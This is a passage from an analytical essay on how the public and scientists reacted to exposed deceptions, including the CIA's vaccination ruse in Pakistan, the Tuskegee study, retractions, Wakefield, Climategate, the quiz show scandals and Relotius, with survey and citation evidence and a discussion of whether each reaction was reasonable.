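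Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent, depending on the vaccine, in districts with strong support for Islamist parties (the 90th percentile) relative to districts with weak support (the 10th). These percentages are proportions of the usual rate. In the 2021 working paper, interviewers could confirm a first dose of the combined diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine for 45 per cent of children and of the measles vaccine for 28 per cent, so the fall was roughly 10 or 11 percentage points. Among children born before the exposure, vaccination rates in the two kinds of district showed no sign of diverging.

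The comparison leaves out any effect that was the same in every district. Any such effect was probably small, since vaccination rates in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support looked much the same before and after the news.

A larger uncertainty comes from how the study measured vaccination. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann counted only doses that an interviewer could see on the child's vaccination card, because parents' memories are unreliable. A child who received polio drops at the door but had no record of them on a card therefore counted as unvaccinated. Only 3.6 per cent of parents said their child had not had the polio vaccine, and that share was even lower in the survey after the exposure. The share of parents who had a card did not change, which is somewhat reassuring, but part of the measured fall could still reflect parents moving away from clinics and record-keeping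 rather than from vaccines.

Separate data on polio cases also support the view that fewer children were protected. After the exposure, each additional standard deviation of Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more cases per district a year, roughly doubling the average. But the data cover only four years, and some of the 2014 cases may have spread from the tribal areas on the Afghan border, where Taliban leaders had banned vaccination drives. The vaccination study excludes those areas.

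### How the Taliban amplified the news

The news and the Taliban's response came so close together that no comparison can fully separate their effects, but several results suggest that the Taliban's messages caused much of the damage.

Vaccination fell more among girls than among boys. In the working paper, each additional standard deviation of Islamist support lowered the rate of confirmed first polio doses by 4.5 percentage points for boys and 7.3 for girls. Unlike the news about the CIA, the sterilisation rumour gave parents a reason to treat their daughters differently, because it mainly concerned girls.

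The fall was also larger where more people got their news from religious leaders, family or local gatherings instead of newspapers and television. Pakistan's mainstream media had covered the ruse thoroughly, but they generally supported vaccination and rejected the conspiracy theories. If the facts alone had put parents off, the fall should have been larger among these media's audiences. However, the survey behind this comparison dates from 2013, and some people may have changed where they got their news because of the scandal.

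Fear of the Taliban seems to explain less of the fall in vaccination. The militants began killing vaccination workers in July 2012, after nearly all the children in the main sample had been born, and vaccination did not fall clearly more in districts with more Taliban violence after accounting for Islamist support. The government also did not send fewer vaccination teams to districts where Islamists were popular. Parents there also became less likely to take sick children to formal doctors and more likely to consult spiritualists, homeopaths or chemists, which suggests that they had lost confidence in medicine more generally.

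The Taliban had not managed this with propaganda alone in the previous decade, and perhaps could not have. The CIA supplied a fact that anyone could confirm, and the Taliban added a false claim about sterilisation. Groups that spread news of a deception in this way can make a population's response much less accurate, even when the original report is accurate. They reach people who would not have read the report, and they have a motive to exaggerate the deception. The Taliban had such a motive because people who distrust state services may come to rely on other groups instead.

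### Did vaccination recover?

Vaccination rates partly recovered. They remained lower among children born around the time of the exposure, but the drop was smaller among those born after mid-2012. From about that time, vaccination teams worked with local religious leaders who endorsed the vaccines, and the teams carried religious texts and videos to show hesitant parents. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest that this caused the recovery. They did not compare districts where religious leaders took part with districts where they did not, so rates may have recovered simply because the news became less prominent.

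A change in the CIA's conduct probably did not start the recovery. In January 2013 the deans of twelve American schools of public health protested to President Obama, and the White House later announced that the CIA had promised not to use vaccination programmes as cover again. By then, most parents of children born in late 2012 had already decided whether to vaccinate them. In April 2013 the Taliban also promised to leave polio teams alone, provided the teams did not spy and the vaccine met Islamic rules.

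### Was refusing the vaccine reasonable?

The ruse gave parents strong reason to distrust vaccinators but little reason to distrust vaccines. Before July 2011, parents had little basis for suspecting that the person at the door was working for a foreign spy agency. Afterwards they knew that this had happened and that even the health workers involved had been unaware of it, so a vaccinator who seemed honest might still be part of a spy operation. But the vaccines used in the ruse were safe, as far as Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann know, and a spy who wants to get into a house has good reason to bring a real vaccine. In the fraudulent paper on the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella), by contrast, the false evidence was against the vaccine itself.

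By the Bayesian standard, the Taliban deserved a little more credence than before, because they had linked vaccination to espionage and in one case had been right. But the ruse should hardly have changed anyone's belief in the story that the polio vaccine sterilised girls, since the CIA would have been about as likely to run the ruse whether or not the story was true.

Refusing the vaccine was therefore a dangerous overcorrection. Polio paralyses about one in 200 of the children it infects, and an unvaccinated child can pass the virus to others. But parents could not test the vaccine themselves and had to judge it by the people who brought it. Demanding that someone they trusted vouch for it would have been a sensible precaution, and the religious leaders later did roughly this.

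### The Tuskegee study and the doctors people avoided

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began observing about 600 poor Black men in Macon County, Alabama, some 400 of whom had syphilis. According to NPR's *Stop Blaming Tuskegee, Critics Say*, the researchers told the men they had come to cure "bad blood" and never told them they had syphilis. When penicillin became widely available in the 1940s, the researchers withheld it so they could follow the disease until the men died. The Associated Press exposed the study in July 1972.

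In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2016, final version 2018), Alsan and Wanamaker estimated the effect of the news on Black men who had not been in the study. Until 1972, death rates among older Black men had been falling towards those of white men. Soon afterwards the gap began to widen again, while the gap between Black and white women did not. Since something else might have changed for Black men in 1972, Alsan and Wanamaker also compared Black men living at different distances from Tuskegee. If the news was responsible, the change should have been greatest among those living nearby, who were most likely to identify with the victims. Any other explanation would need a cause that affected Black men but not white men or Black women, and affected them more the closer they lived to Tuskegee.

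*The Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis* (Alsan, Wanamaker and Hardeman, 2019) summarises findings that older Black men had about 22 per cent fewer contacts with doctors outside hospital in 1973–77 than in the four years up to 1972 (95 per cent confidence interval 10.5 to 33.4). Their death rate rose by about 7 per cent (interval 2.6 to 11.6). Both effects were larger near Tuskegee. Alsan and Wanamaker calculate that life expectancy at age 45 fell by up to 1.5 years, which would account for about 35 per cent of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

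The economist Robert Kaestner re-examined the mortality data in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (2024) and concluded that the original analysis rested on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods and gives no credible evidence of extra deaths. He accepts that the Tuskegee study could plausibly have made Black Americans distrust doctors.

The mortality estimate is the less secure of the two for other reasons as well. If a man dies because he stopped seeing his doctor, he usually dies some years later, and other causes can intervene in that time. The main death records also start in 1968, only four years before the exposure, which leaves a short period for checking whether mortality among Black men near Tuskegee was already following a different trend. To look further back, Alsan and Wanamaker had to estimate population figures for the years between the 1960 census and 1968.

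The evidence that the news led people to avoid doctors by making them mistrustful is weaker still. Alsan and Wanamaker's data on mistrust of doctors come from a single survey in 1998, 26 years after the exposure. The survey can show that mistrust was higher in some groups and places than in others at that time, but not that it rose in 1972.

### Does knowing about Tuskegee explain mistrust?

*The Legacy of Tuskegee and Trust in Medical Care* (Brandon, Isaac and LaVeist, 2005) found that knowing about the Tuskegee study did not predict mistrust of medical care among adults surveyed by telephone in Baltimore. Black respondents trusted medical care less than white respondents did, but they were no more likely to know about the study. The researchers concluded that the difference in trust probably comes from wider historical and personal experience.

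The epidemiologist Ralph Katz reached a similar conclusion about medical research. At a bioethics conference in 1994, almost every speaker assumed that Tuskegee had made Black Americans unwilling to take part in studies. Katz and a few colleagues searched the literature for evidence of this and found none. Over the next 14 years, they surveyed thousands of people in seven cities. Their questionnaire, described by Claudio (2007) in *Environmental Justice*, measured willingness to take part separately from fear of being used as a guinea pig. Black respondents were twice as wary as white respondents but just as willing to take part, and NPR reports that willingness was not associated with knowing about Tuskegee. But saying yes in a survey is easier than enrolling in a trial, so the result may overstate how many people would enroll.

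These surveys don't refute Alsan and Wanamaker's findings about older men in the 1970s. Someone who has never heard of Tuskegee can still grow up in a family that avoids doctors because of it. Comparing people who know about Tuskegee with people who don't can also hide an effect, because those who know tend to have more education and income, which may give them better experiences of medical care. The men who cut back most on seeing doctors after 1972 were Southerners with below-average income and education. The surveys are better evidence against the claim that the mistrust would largely disappear if people could forget Tuskegee.

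By contrast, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Lasting Impact of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study*, found that Black Americans near Tuskegee were much slower than their white neighbours to get vaccinated against COVID-19, and that this gap was wider than in places further away. According to the University of Georgia's *Study underlines role of past injustices in medical mistrust*, they found no such pattern around Tulsa, Oklahoma, where a white mob massacred Black residents in 1921. They attribute the difference to federal health agencies, which had been involved in the syphilis study and were now promoting the vaccine. But Tulsa is a long way from the Deep South, so a comparison with similar rural counties in Mississippi or Georgia would be a stricter test of whether the syphilis study caused the gap.

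### Was avoiding doctors reasonable?

Alsan and Wanamaker offer a Bayesian model in which avoiding doctors after the exposure can be rational. Suppose a man thinks it 70 per cent likely that three quarters of doctors are trustworthy, and 30 per cent likely that only a quarter are. If he learns as much from the news about Tuskegee as he would from one bad visit, the likelihood he gives the first possibility falls from 70 to 44 per cent. The chance that the next doctor he sees is trustworthy is then 47 per cent. If a visit is worth the cost and trouble only when that chance is above 50 per cent, he should stay at home.

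A second man starts with the same opinion but had one good experience with a doctor in his youth. That raised his confidence to 88 per cent, and the news brings it back to 70. His chance of seeing a trustworthy doctor is 60 per cent, so he should keep seeing doctors. The model therefore predicts the largest response among people with little experience of medical care. This would fit the large response among poor Southern men if, as seems likely, they had seen fewer doctors.

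The conclusion depends on how much a government experiment reveals about an ordinary doctor. If the news is weaker evidence than a bad visit and divides the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, the first man's confidence falls only to 61 per cent, and he should still see the doctor. The experiment lasted forty years, and the profession did not stop it even though the researchers had published results in medical journals since the 1930s, so it was not the secret of a few bad doctors. But a family doctor treating high blood pressure had no experiment to protect and might never have heard of this one.

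Whether the men overcorrected also depends on what they lost. If Alsan and Wanamaker are right about mortality, the care these men avoided would have kept many of them alive, and their distrust was far too broad. If Kaestner is right, there is no good evidence that avoiding care shortened their lives, and it is much harder to say they were wrong.

Some beliefs about Tuskegee go beyond the evidence. The researchers recruited men who already had syphilis, but some people think the researchers injected them with it. But the response that Katz found toward medical research, the field in which the deception took place, seems close to what the evidence warrants. Black respondents were warier than white ones but no less willing to take part, and a wary volunteer is more likely to ask what the researchers intend to do and what treatment they might withhold.

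## What followed the exposure of scientific fraud?

When a paper turns out to be fraudulent or badly mistaken, the journal can retract it by publishing a notice that readers should no longer rely on it. Other scientists can read the notice, examine the data and decide whether to keep using the author's other work. Most of the public hears about a fraud only from the news, if at all, and can't judge the evidence.

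Scientists also leave a better record of how they respond, because each of their papers lists the earlier papers it draws on. A fall in citations shows that scientists rely on a paper less, whatever they privately think of its author.

### The guilty author's other papers

In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied 1,737 authors, each with one retracted paper and about 26 earlier papers that had not been retracted. They compared citations to each earlier paper after the retraction with citations to papers from the same field and year that had been cited at the same rate until then.

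When someone other than the authors had reported the problem, citations to an earlier paper fell by 4.7 per cent in the first two years after the retraction and by 12.5 per cent after five or more. The loss was small for any one paper, but an author's earlier papers together lost about 2.4 citations a year, nearly as many as the retracted paper itself (2.9).

Some loss is reasonable, because an author who published one false result is more likely than others to have published another, and nobody has rechecked most of the older work. How much is reasonable depends on why the journal retracted the paper, but the 12.5 per cent average combines frauds with honest mistakes.

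When authors reported the error themselves, as they did in about a fifth of all retractions, their earlier papers lost no detectable citations, although the retracted paper still lost over 80 per cent of its citations, as in other cases. Lu and colleagues suggest that scientists may be rewarding honesty, or that self-reported errors are more innocent. Fraudsters rarely report themselves, so a self-reported error is probably an honest one, and the finding doesn't show that a fraudster could avoid losing citations to earlier papers by confessing.

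Studies seem to conflict on whether eminence protects scientists after a retraction. *Does Science Self-Correct?* (Clancy) describes a 2019 study by Jin, Jones, Lu and Uzzi of retracted papers with several authors. The most eminent tenth of authors lost almost no citations to their other work, while the rest lost significantly. But *The career effects of scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) found that eminent scientists lost more than less distinguished ones if the retraction involved misconduct, and that eminence made no difference after honest mistakes.

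Both results make sense if readers are trying to work out who was to blame. When a professor and a student write a bad paper together, readers may assume that the student did the faulty work. That excuse is weaker once an inquiry has established misconduct, and a famous scientist has more trust to lose. Blaming the student can be unfair to junior authors, who lose more than citations. According to *Characterizing the effect of retractions on scientific careers* (2023), authors with less than ten years of publishing experience kept less senior and less productive collaborators after a retraction.

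### Innocent researchers in the same field

In *Retractions* (2014), Azoulay, Furman and colleagues studied papers that other people had written on the same subjects as retracted papers. They started with about 1,100 biomedical retractions and found some 60,000 related articles using the keywords that professional indexers assign to papers. Their controls were the articles printed immediately before and after each related article in the same journal issue.

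After a retraction, citations to the related articles fell by about 6 per cent relative to the controls and showed no sign of recovering. The proportional drop for the retracted paper itself was roughly ten times as large, but there were about 60 related articles for each retraction. The average field lost 75 citations in total, about as many as one of its most successful papers would receive. Scientists also published fewer new papers in these fields, and funding from the US National Institutes of Health fell even more sharply.

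| Type of retraction or article | Change in citations to related articles |
|---|---|
| Findings still valid (for example, the publisher printed the paper twice) | No detectable change |
| Findings invalid, no sign of intent to deceive | No decline on average |
| Findings invalid, intentional deception | About −8% |
| Findings invalid, related article had cited the retracted paper | About −15% |
| Findings invalid, retracted paper had cited the related article | About +6% |

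The last two rows suggest that scientists were partly selective about which related work they trusted. They relied less on work that had built on the false result and more on the older, sound work that the false result had drawn on.

The difference between fraud and honest mistakes is harder to justify, because the retracted findings were invalid in both groups. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that scientists avoid a field tainted by fraud partly because they fear for their own reputations. In support, they found that university researchers accounted for the decline in citations to related articles. Researchers at companies, who presumably care more about developing a product than about their standing among academics, hardly reduced their citations.

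If that explanation is right, much of the decline was overcorrection. But fraud could also be a sign that others in the field are cheating, or that honest work there isn't producing results. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön made up spectacular results with organic materials, and later work suggested that the effect he claimed was impossible with those materials, so leaving that line of research was sensible. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang falsely claimed to have taken stem cells from a cloned human embryo. His government cut back its investment in stem cell research for five years, and other scientists neglected all of his work. But in 2007 Harvard researchers showed that some of his lesser claims pointed to a useful method of producing stem cells.

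Azoulay and colleagues can't say how many fields resemble Schön's and how many resemble Hwang's. The contrast between companies and universities appeared only in basic research, which made up over 90 per cent of the related papers. Still, this is one of the few real cases in which researchers have compared two groups that had access to the same evidence but different reasons to react to it.

### Citing a retracted paper without saying so

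Some scientists keep using the fraudulent paper itself. *Self-correction in science* (Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl, 2022) compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with similar unretracted papers. Citations to the retracted papers fell from about five a year to two, while citations to the others rose from four to five.

Biomedical articles that cite retracted papers rarely warn readers of the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 (5.4 per cent) came from articles that acknowledged the retraction. Authors cited the papers in much the same parts of their articles as before the retraction, mostly the introduction and discussion, which suggests that they were using them for the same purposes.

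Most of these authors probably didn't know about the retraction. Journals announce a retraction in a notice that a researcher with an old copy of the paper may never see, and some researchers copy references from other articles without looking them up. The 5.4 per cent may also slightly understate awareness, because the search detected it only when a word such as "retracted" appeared near the citation or the authors also cited the notice.

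Scientists as a group can therefore trust a fraudulent result too much and other work in the same field too little. Those who hear about the fraud avoid its author and sometimes the whole field, while those who don't keep citing the false result. Publicity helps reach the second group. Hsiao and Schneider list earlier studies of notorious papers, in which a much larger share of citations mentioned the retraction. The best known of those papers concerned a childhood vaccine.

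### Wakefield and the MMR vaccine

In February 1998 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a paper by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and twelve colleagues about twelve children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents of eight of the children linked the onset of symptoms to the combined MMR vaccine. Wakefield and his colleagues wrote that they had not proved a connection, but at a press conference he recommended separate vaccines against measles, mumps and rubella instead.

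Coverage of the story peaked in 2001 and 2002, when reporters repeatedly asked the prime minister, Tony Blair, whether his baby son had had the MMR vaccine and he declined to answer. By then large studies had found no link with autism. *Towards a Better Map* (Hargreaves, Lewis and Speers, 2003) reported that 53 per cent of people in Britain thought that because both sides had received equal media coverage, there was equal evidence for each. Only 23 per cent knew that most of the evidence favoured the vaccine.

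In February 2004 the journalist Brian Deer revealed in *The Sunday Times* that lawyers preparing a case against vaccine manufacturers had been paying Wakefield, and that some of the children were involved in the case. The next month, ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the paper's suggestion of a link. In 2009 Deer reported that Wakefield had altered the children's medical histories. *The Lancet* retracted the paper on 2 February 2010, days after a panel of the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found that he had acted dishonestly.

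The health service in England records how many children have had a first dose of MMR by their second birthday. Doctors offer it at about 13 months, so each year's figure mainly reflects decisions parents made about a year earlier.

| Children who turned two in the year from April | Roughly when their first dose was due | Share vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1994–95 | 92% |
| 1997 | 1996–97 | 91% |
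| 2000 | 1999–2000 | 87% |
| 2003 | 2002–03 | 80% |
| 2004 | 2003–04 | 81% |
| 2005 | 2004–05 | 84% |
| 2008 | 2007–08 | 85% |
| 2009 | 2008–09 | 88% |
| 2010 | 2009–10 | 89% |
| 2013 | 2012–13 | 93% |
| 2024 | 2023–24 | 89% |

The retraction can't have caused most of the recovery in vaccination. The vaccination rate rose by 13 percentage points from its lowest level to its peak, and at least 8 of those points came before the retraction, because nearly all the children who turned two in the year to March 2010 had been due their first dose well before it. The same was true of most children counted the following year.

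Deer's first report is more likely to have raised vaccination. The rate had stopped falling shortly before the report appeared, but it was 3 points higher among the first children whose dose was due entirely afterwards than in the group before them. Fading press interest in the alleged danger and new studies that kept finding no link could also have contributed. The report's effect is hard to separate from these because no group of English parents missed the news and could serve as a comparison. The rate then hardly moved for three years. It rose again after measles returned and the government launched a campaign in 2008 to vaccinate children who had missed their doses. A large outbreak around Swansea in 2012 and 2013 reminded parents again what the disease was like.

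MMR vaccination fell by 11 percentage points between children who turned two in 1997 and those who did in 2003, while vaccination against diphtheria fell by only about 2 points and stayed near 94 per cent. Most parents who avoided MMR still accepted other injections from the same doctors and nurses. In the terms used earlier, their distrust was wrong but highly specific. By contrast, in the parts of Pakistan where the CIA's ruse did the most damage, families turned away from several vaccines and from doctors.

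The decline since 2013 looks different because uptake of other childhood vaccines in England has also fallen. This suggests causes that affect all of them, such as trouble getting appointments or a wider loss of confidence since the pandemic.

The long delay before the retraction of Wakefield's paper made it harder to warn scientists. Hsiao and Schneider report that 38 per cent of citations to the paper between 2005 and 2010 mentioned that it had been partly or fully retracted, compared with 72 per cent from 2011 to 2018.

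Belief in the autism link has survived both the exposure and the retraction of Wakefield's 1998 paper. In 2024 Gallup found that 13 per cent of Americans thought vaccines cause autism, up from 6 per cent in 2015, while 36 per cent thought they don't and 51 per cent were unsure. Belief left over from the paper should shrink as people forget it, so most of the increase must have come from people still spreading the claim. Some of those people now hold office, and in November 2025, under the health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link. Americans who accept the claim today may never have heard of Wakefield, and exposing his fraud again would do little to change their minds.

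### News that studies fail to replicate

In the 2010s psychologists discovered a problem that affected much of their field, not just one dishonest researcher as in the Wakefield case. When a large team repeated 100 published psychology experiments, it reproduced the original result in only a third to a half of them. Some researchers in the field had committed fraud, but many of the failures probably came from questionable research practices, such as trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked. These practices fall between honest error and deception, since many researchers who used them thought they were acceptable.

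Anvari and Lakens (2018), in *The replicability crisis and public trust in psychological science*, tested how news of psychology's replication problems affects public trust. They divided 1,129 people, mostly Europeans, into four groups. One group read about failed replications, another also read about questionable research practices, and a third read about both and about the reforms that psychologists had proposed. All three trusted past psychological research less than a control group that read none of this. News of the reforms did not help, and the people who read about them also trusted future research less than the control group did, although their trust in it did not differ significantly from that of the other two informed groups.

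Wingen, Berkessel and Englich (2019), in *Public Trust in Psychology in Light of the Replication Crisis*, ran five studies with 1,451 people in total. Participants who read that 39 of 100 studies had replicated trusted psychologists much less than those who read that 83 had. This is what a well-calibrated public should do. The researchers then tried three ways of repairing the damage, which Wingen, in *Trust in Science*, explains in more detail:

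- Some participants learned that psychologists had become more transparent, for example by publishing their data and announcing their analyses in advance.
- Others read an explanation of the failures. One version blamed questionable practices, and another blamed unnoticed differences between the original experiments and the replications.
- In the last experiment, participants learned that psychological findings had become replicable again.

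None of these attempts significantly restored trust. The third failure is the most surprising, because better replication rates should have raised trust. Participants may have doubted the improvement because the news came from the same profession that had produced the bad news. Doubt would have been reasonable, since the blog Replication Index reports that a large project by Tyner and colleagues (2026) replicated only about half of the originally significant claims it tested.

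However, the groups in these repair experiments had at most 100 people each, and Wingen acknowledges that small improvements could have gone unnoticed. With groups that small, the researchers had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.4 standard deviations. A later German experiment with 390 people replaced the few paragraphs of text with an eleven-minute film about the crisis and the reforms. It found an improvement of about 0.26 standard deviations compared with a film about the crisis alone. Wingen and colleagues would have missed an effect of that size more often than not.

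The German viewers also distinguished more sharply between old and new research. Compared with those who learned only about the crisis, people who saw the film about reforms rated current findings slightly higher (5.3 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale) and findings from before the crisis much lower (3.7 against 4.4). An effective repair should have both effects, since the reforms did nothing to improve the old studies. A single question about trust in psychology would have combined the two effects and perhaps shown no change.

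All of these experiments measured trust within minutes of giving people information they would rarely have come across otherwise. In a nationally representative German survey, Mede and colleagues found that most people had not heard of the replication crisis. Most saw attempts to repeat studies as a sign that science checks and corrects itself, though supporters of the far-right party AfD were more inclined to conclude that science can't be trusted. *The replication crisis lowers the public's trust in psychology* (Warren, 2019) reports that Wingen and colleagues don't recommend hiding failed replications to protect trust. If psychologists hid them and the public later found out, people would be reacting to an actual deception.

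### Climategate, an accusation that inquiries rejected

People can also lose trust over a deception that didn't happen. In November 2009 someone broke into the servers of the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia and published thousands of its emails. The Week's *What impact did 'Climategate' have on public opinion?* says critics took the most damaging phrases out of context and presented them as proof of a conspiracy to make people believe in climate change. A few months later the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews the science, had to admit that a prediction about Himalayan glaciers in one of its reports had no proper support. This was an error rather than a deception, but it seemed to confirm the accusation.

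Several inquiries cleared the scientists of dishonesty. The fullest, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, reported in July 2010 that their rigour and honesty were not in doubt. But it criticised them for resisting requests for their data, and called a graph they had supplied for a 1999 report misleading because it came without an explanation of how they had combined two kinds of temperature record.

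Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2013), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, compared national surveys of Americans from before and after the Climategate emails appeared. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71 per cent in late 2008 to 57 per cent in early 2010, and trust in scientists also fell. The researchers concluded that the scandal had a significant effect on both. They also considered other explanations for the decline, including the recession, a change of government, less news about the climate and an unusually cold winter. Two surveys more than a year apart can't separate the scandal's effect from the effects of these other causes.

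Other polling found much less damage. *Trust in Scientists*, from Stanford University's Political Psychology Research Group, reports no meaningful change in public trust in environmental scientists. The two results are easier to reconcile if only part of the population lost trust. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* reports that the loss was mainly among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views, and that Americans overall still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming.

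Prejudice probably explains some of this pattern, but people who already had doubts can also reasonably respond more strongly to ambiguous evidence. In the *Harbour Gazette* example, one false claim lowered a doubtful reader's confidence much more than a loyal reader's. The second survey took place in December 2009 and January 2010, before any of the main inquiries had reported, so its respondents were reacting to an unresolved accusation. To show that they overcorrected, researchers would have to know whether the same people regained their trust after the scientists were cleared.

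### Why the average hardly moves

Trust in scientists is still fairly high in most of the world. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna et al., 2025) surveyed 71,922 people and found average trust of 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. No country had low trust overall. People were more confident in scientists' ability than in their character. Seventy-eight per cent thought scientists were qualified to do important research, compared with 57 per cent who thought most were honest.

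In Britain, trust in scientists rose during the Wakefield affair. In Ipsos polls, the share of people who trusted scientists to tell the truth rose from 63 per cent in 1997 to 71 per cent in 2011, a year after the Climategate inquiries and the retraction of Wakefield's paper. It reached 85 per cent in 2018 and had fallen to about 74 per cent by 2023.

The effect is small partly because few people follow these cases closely. If a quarter of the public hears about a fraud and one in ten of those people stops trusting scientists, the national figure falls by 2.5 points, which an ordinary poll can barely distinguish from chance. Poll questions are also very broad. A parent who concludes that Wakefield was a fraud need not change their answer about "scientists", especially since other scientists had said all along that he was wrong. Readers deceived by a newspaper usually haven't heard such objections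 from its staff, because the people who vouched for the stories had invented them.

A small response is also roughly what the evidence warrants. There are millions of scientists, and one proven fraud is little evidence about the rest. Anonymous surveys give a better idea of how common fraud is. In a 2009 review of such surveys, Daniele Fanelli found that about 2 per cent of scientists admitted having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once. The true figure must be higher, since not everyone will confess even anonymously, but it would have to be many times higher for most scientists to be dishonest. The four in ten people in Cologna's survey who did not call most scientists honest therefore seem to trust scientists' honesty too little, though this need not be the result of any particular scandal.

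The largest recent fall in Americans' confidence in scientists came during bitter political arguments about lockdowns, masks and vaccines, rather than after a fraud. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest dropped from 87 per cent in April 2020 to 73 per cent in October 2023. Among Republicans it dropped from 85 to 61 per cent, while Democrats' confidence declined slightly. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record at the time, after one publisher discovered that it had printed thousands of articles of doubtful origin. A year later, Americans' confidence in scientists had risen to 76 per cent.

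## What followed scandals at media companies and online platforms?

In the three cases here, most of the audience stayed after the company was caught deceiving them, even when surveys recorded a steep fall in trust. This suggests that trust does not closely guide people's decisions to change channels, cancel a subscription or delete an account.

### The rigged quiz shows

In the mid-1950s American television networks began broadcasting quiz shows with large prizes. Charles Van Doren, a Columbia University lecturer and the most famous champion, won $129,000 on *Twenty One* with answers the producers had given him. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Quiz Show Scandals* (1997), former contestants went public in August and September 1958. One of them, James Snodgrass, had sent himself his scripted questions and answers by registered mail before he went on air. Nearly a hundred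 people still lied to a New York grand jury to protect their reputations. Van Doren confessed to a congressional committee on 2 November 1959.

The trade magazine *Broadcasting* commissioned surveys just before and just after the confession. It reported that the share of people who had changed their opinion of the television industry rose from 19 to 51 per cent, although respondents weren't asked how their opinion had changed. The share who wanted the quizzes back fell from 57 to 40 per cent. Most people had already heard the accusations, so the confession apparently affected them more than the accusations had. A Bayesian would expect this, because the confession proved intent.

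A month later the pollster Elmo Roper told regulators that the public had kept the affair in perspective. In his survey, 64 per cent thought the rigging very wrong but said "you can't condemn all of television" for it, and only 4 per cent thought it showed how bad television was. However, 45 per cent suspected similar deception in at least some other kinds of programme. Broadcasting's *What Public Really Thinks of TV* (1959) reports that the industry's new Television Information Office had paid for the survey. Roper had no earlier answers for comparison, so he could not show that trust had held steady.

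In a survey, the market researcher Louis Cheskin found more damage than Roper did. TIME's *Magazines Preferred* reports that the share of consumers with a favourable view of television as an advertising medium fell from 83 to 49 per cent after the scandals, then began to recover. Cheskin may have found more damage because he asked about television as a place for advertisements.

Television news seems to have kept the public's trust after the quiz show scandals. When Roper asked which medium people would believe if reports conflicted, 30 per cent chose television and 32 per cent newspapers. By 1961 television was ahead, according to Jacobson (1969). Carter and Greenberg (1965), in *Newspapers or Television*, suspected that Roper's wording favoured television and tested it on more than 500 adults around San Jose, California. Asked about each medium separately, people said they believed 82 per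 cent of the news on television and 68 per cent of the news in newspapers, an even larger lead. Among those who preferred television when reports conflicted, 29 per cent gave reasons such as being able to see events happen, although viewers had also seen Van Doren pretend to struggle over his answers on a rigged quiz. But newsrooms had not rigged the quizzes, so it was reasonable to judge television news separately.

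Viewers abandoned the quiz shows, whose ratings had plummeted by October 1958, but they kept watching television. Nielsen ratings printed in The Radio Annual (1960) put the average evening audience at 8.82 million homes in 1958 and 8.87 million in 1959, though more homes owned a set by then. In the last three months of 1959, around the time of the confession, the audience was about 3 per cent smaller than a year before. But it was up in November and down in October and December, so the confession had no clear effect.

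According to History Matters' *A Make-Believe World*, the networks aired 24 quiz shows in prime time in 1958, but soon after the revelations they replaced them largely with filmed series, many of them Westerns. Because the networks removed the quiz shows themselves, viewers who distrusted the shows could keep watching television. The case is therefore a poor test of whether people will give up a medium they enjoy.

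### A star reporter at *Der Spiegel*

On 19 December 2018 the German news magazine *Der Spiegel* revealed that Claas Relotius, one of its prize-winning reporters, had been inventing people, places and quotations for years. A colleague, Juan Moreno, had exposed him after checking their joint story about a vigilante group on the Mexican border. Moreno's editors at first suspected him of jealousy. Brigitte Fehrle, a member of the commission that investigated the case, writes in *The Relotius Scandal* that almost all of Relotius's articles were inaccurate or entirely false.

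Researchers asked Germans how much they trusted individual news outlets in early 2018 and again in early 2019, weeks after the exposure. Hölig and Hasebrink reported the results in the *Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2018* and the *Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2019*.

| Average trust from 0 to 10, among people who know the outlet | 2018 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Der Spiegel* | 6.35 | 6.0 | −0.35 |
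| *Focus* (rival magazine) | 6.27 | 6.0 | about −0.3 |
| *Stern* (rival magazine) | 6.10 | 5.8 | about −0.3 |
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (newspaper) | 6.54 | 6.5 | about 0 |
| *Tagesschau* (public television news) | 7.01 | 7.0 | about 0 |

Hölig and Hasebrink note that trust in *Der Spiegel* fell more than trust in any other outlet, and they think Relotius was probably part of the reason. But in a difference-in-differences comparison, it fell less than a tenth of a point more than trust in *Focus* and *Stern*, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Either the scandal barely reduced trust in *Der Spiegel*, or it reduced trust in all three magazines about equally. The newspaper in the table is a useful check because Relotius had also written for its magazine supplement, and trust in the newspaper hardly changed.

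Sales followed a similar pattern. In the last quarter of 2019 *Der Spiegel* sold about 691,000 copies an issue, down less than 3 per cent from a year earlier, while *Stern* lost 8.4 per cent, according to Public Relations Germany's *Trend towards e-paper* (2020). EUWID's *Decline in circulation figures slows in Q2 2019* (2019) reports that sales of German popular magazines had fallen by 5.2 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2019. The magazine at the centre of the scandal was therefore shrinking more slowly than the market. Subscriptions may have hidden some disillusionment, since they hold up better than newsstand sales and readers have to cancel them to leave.

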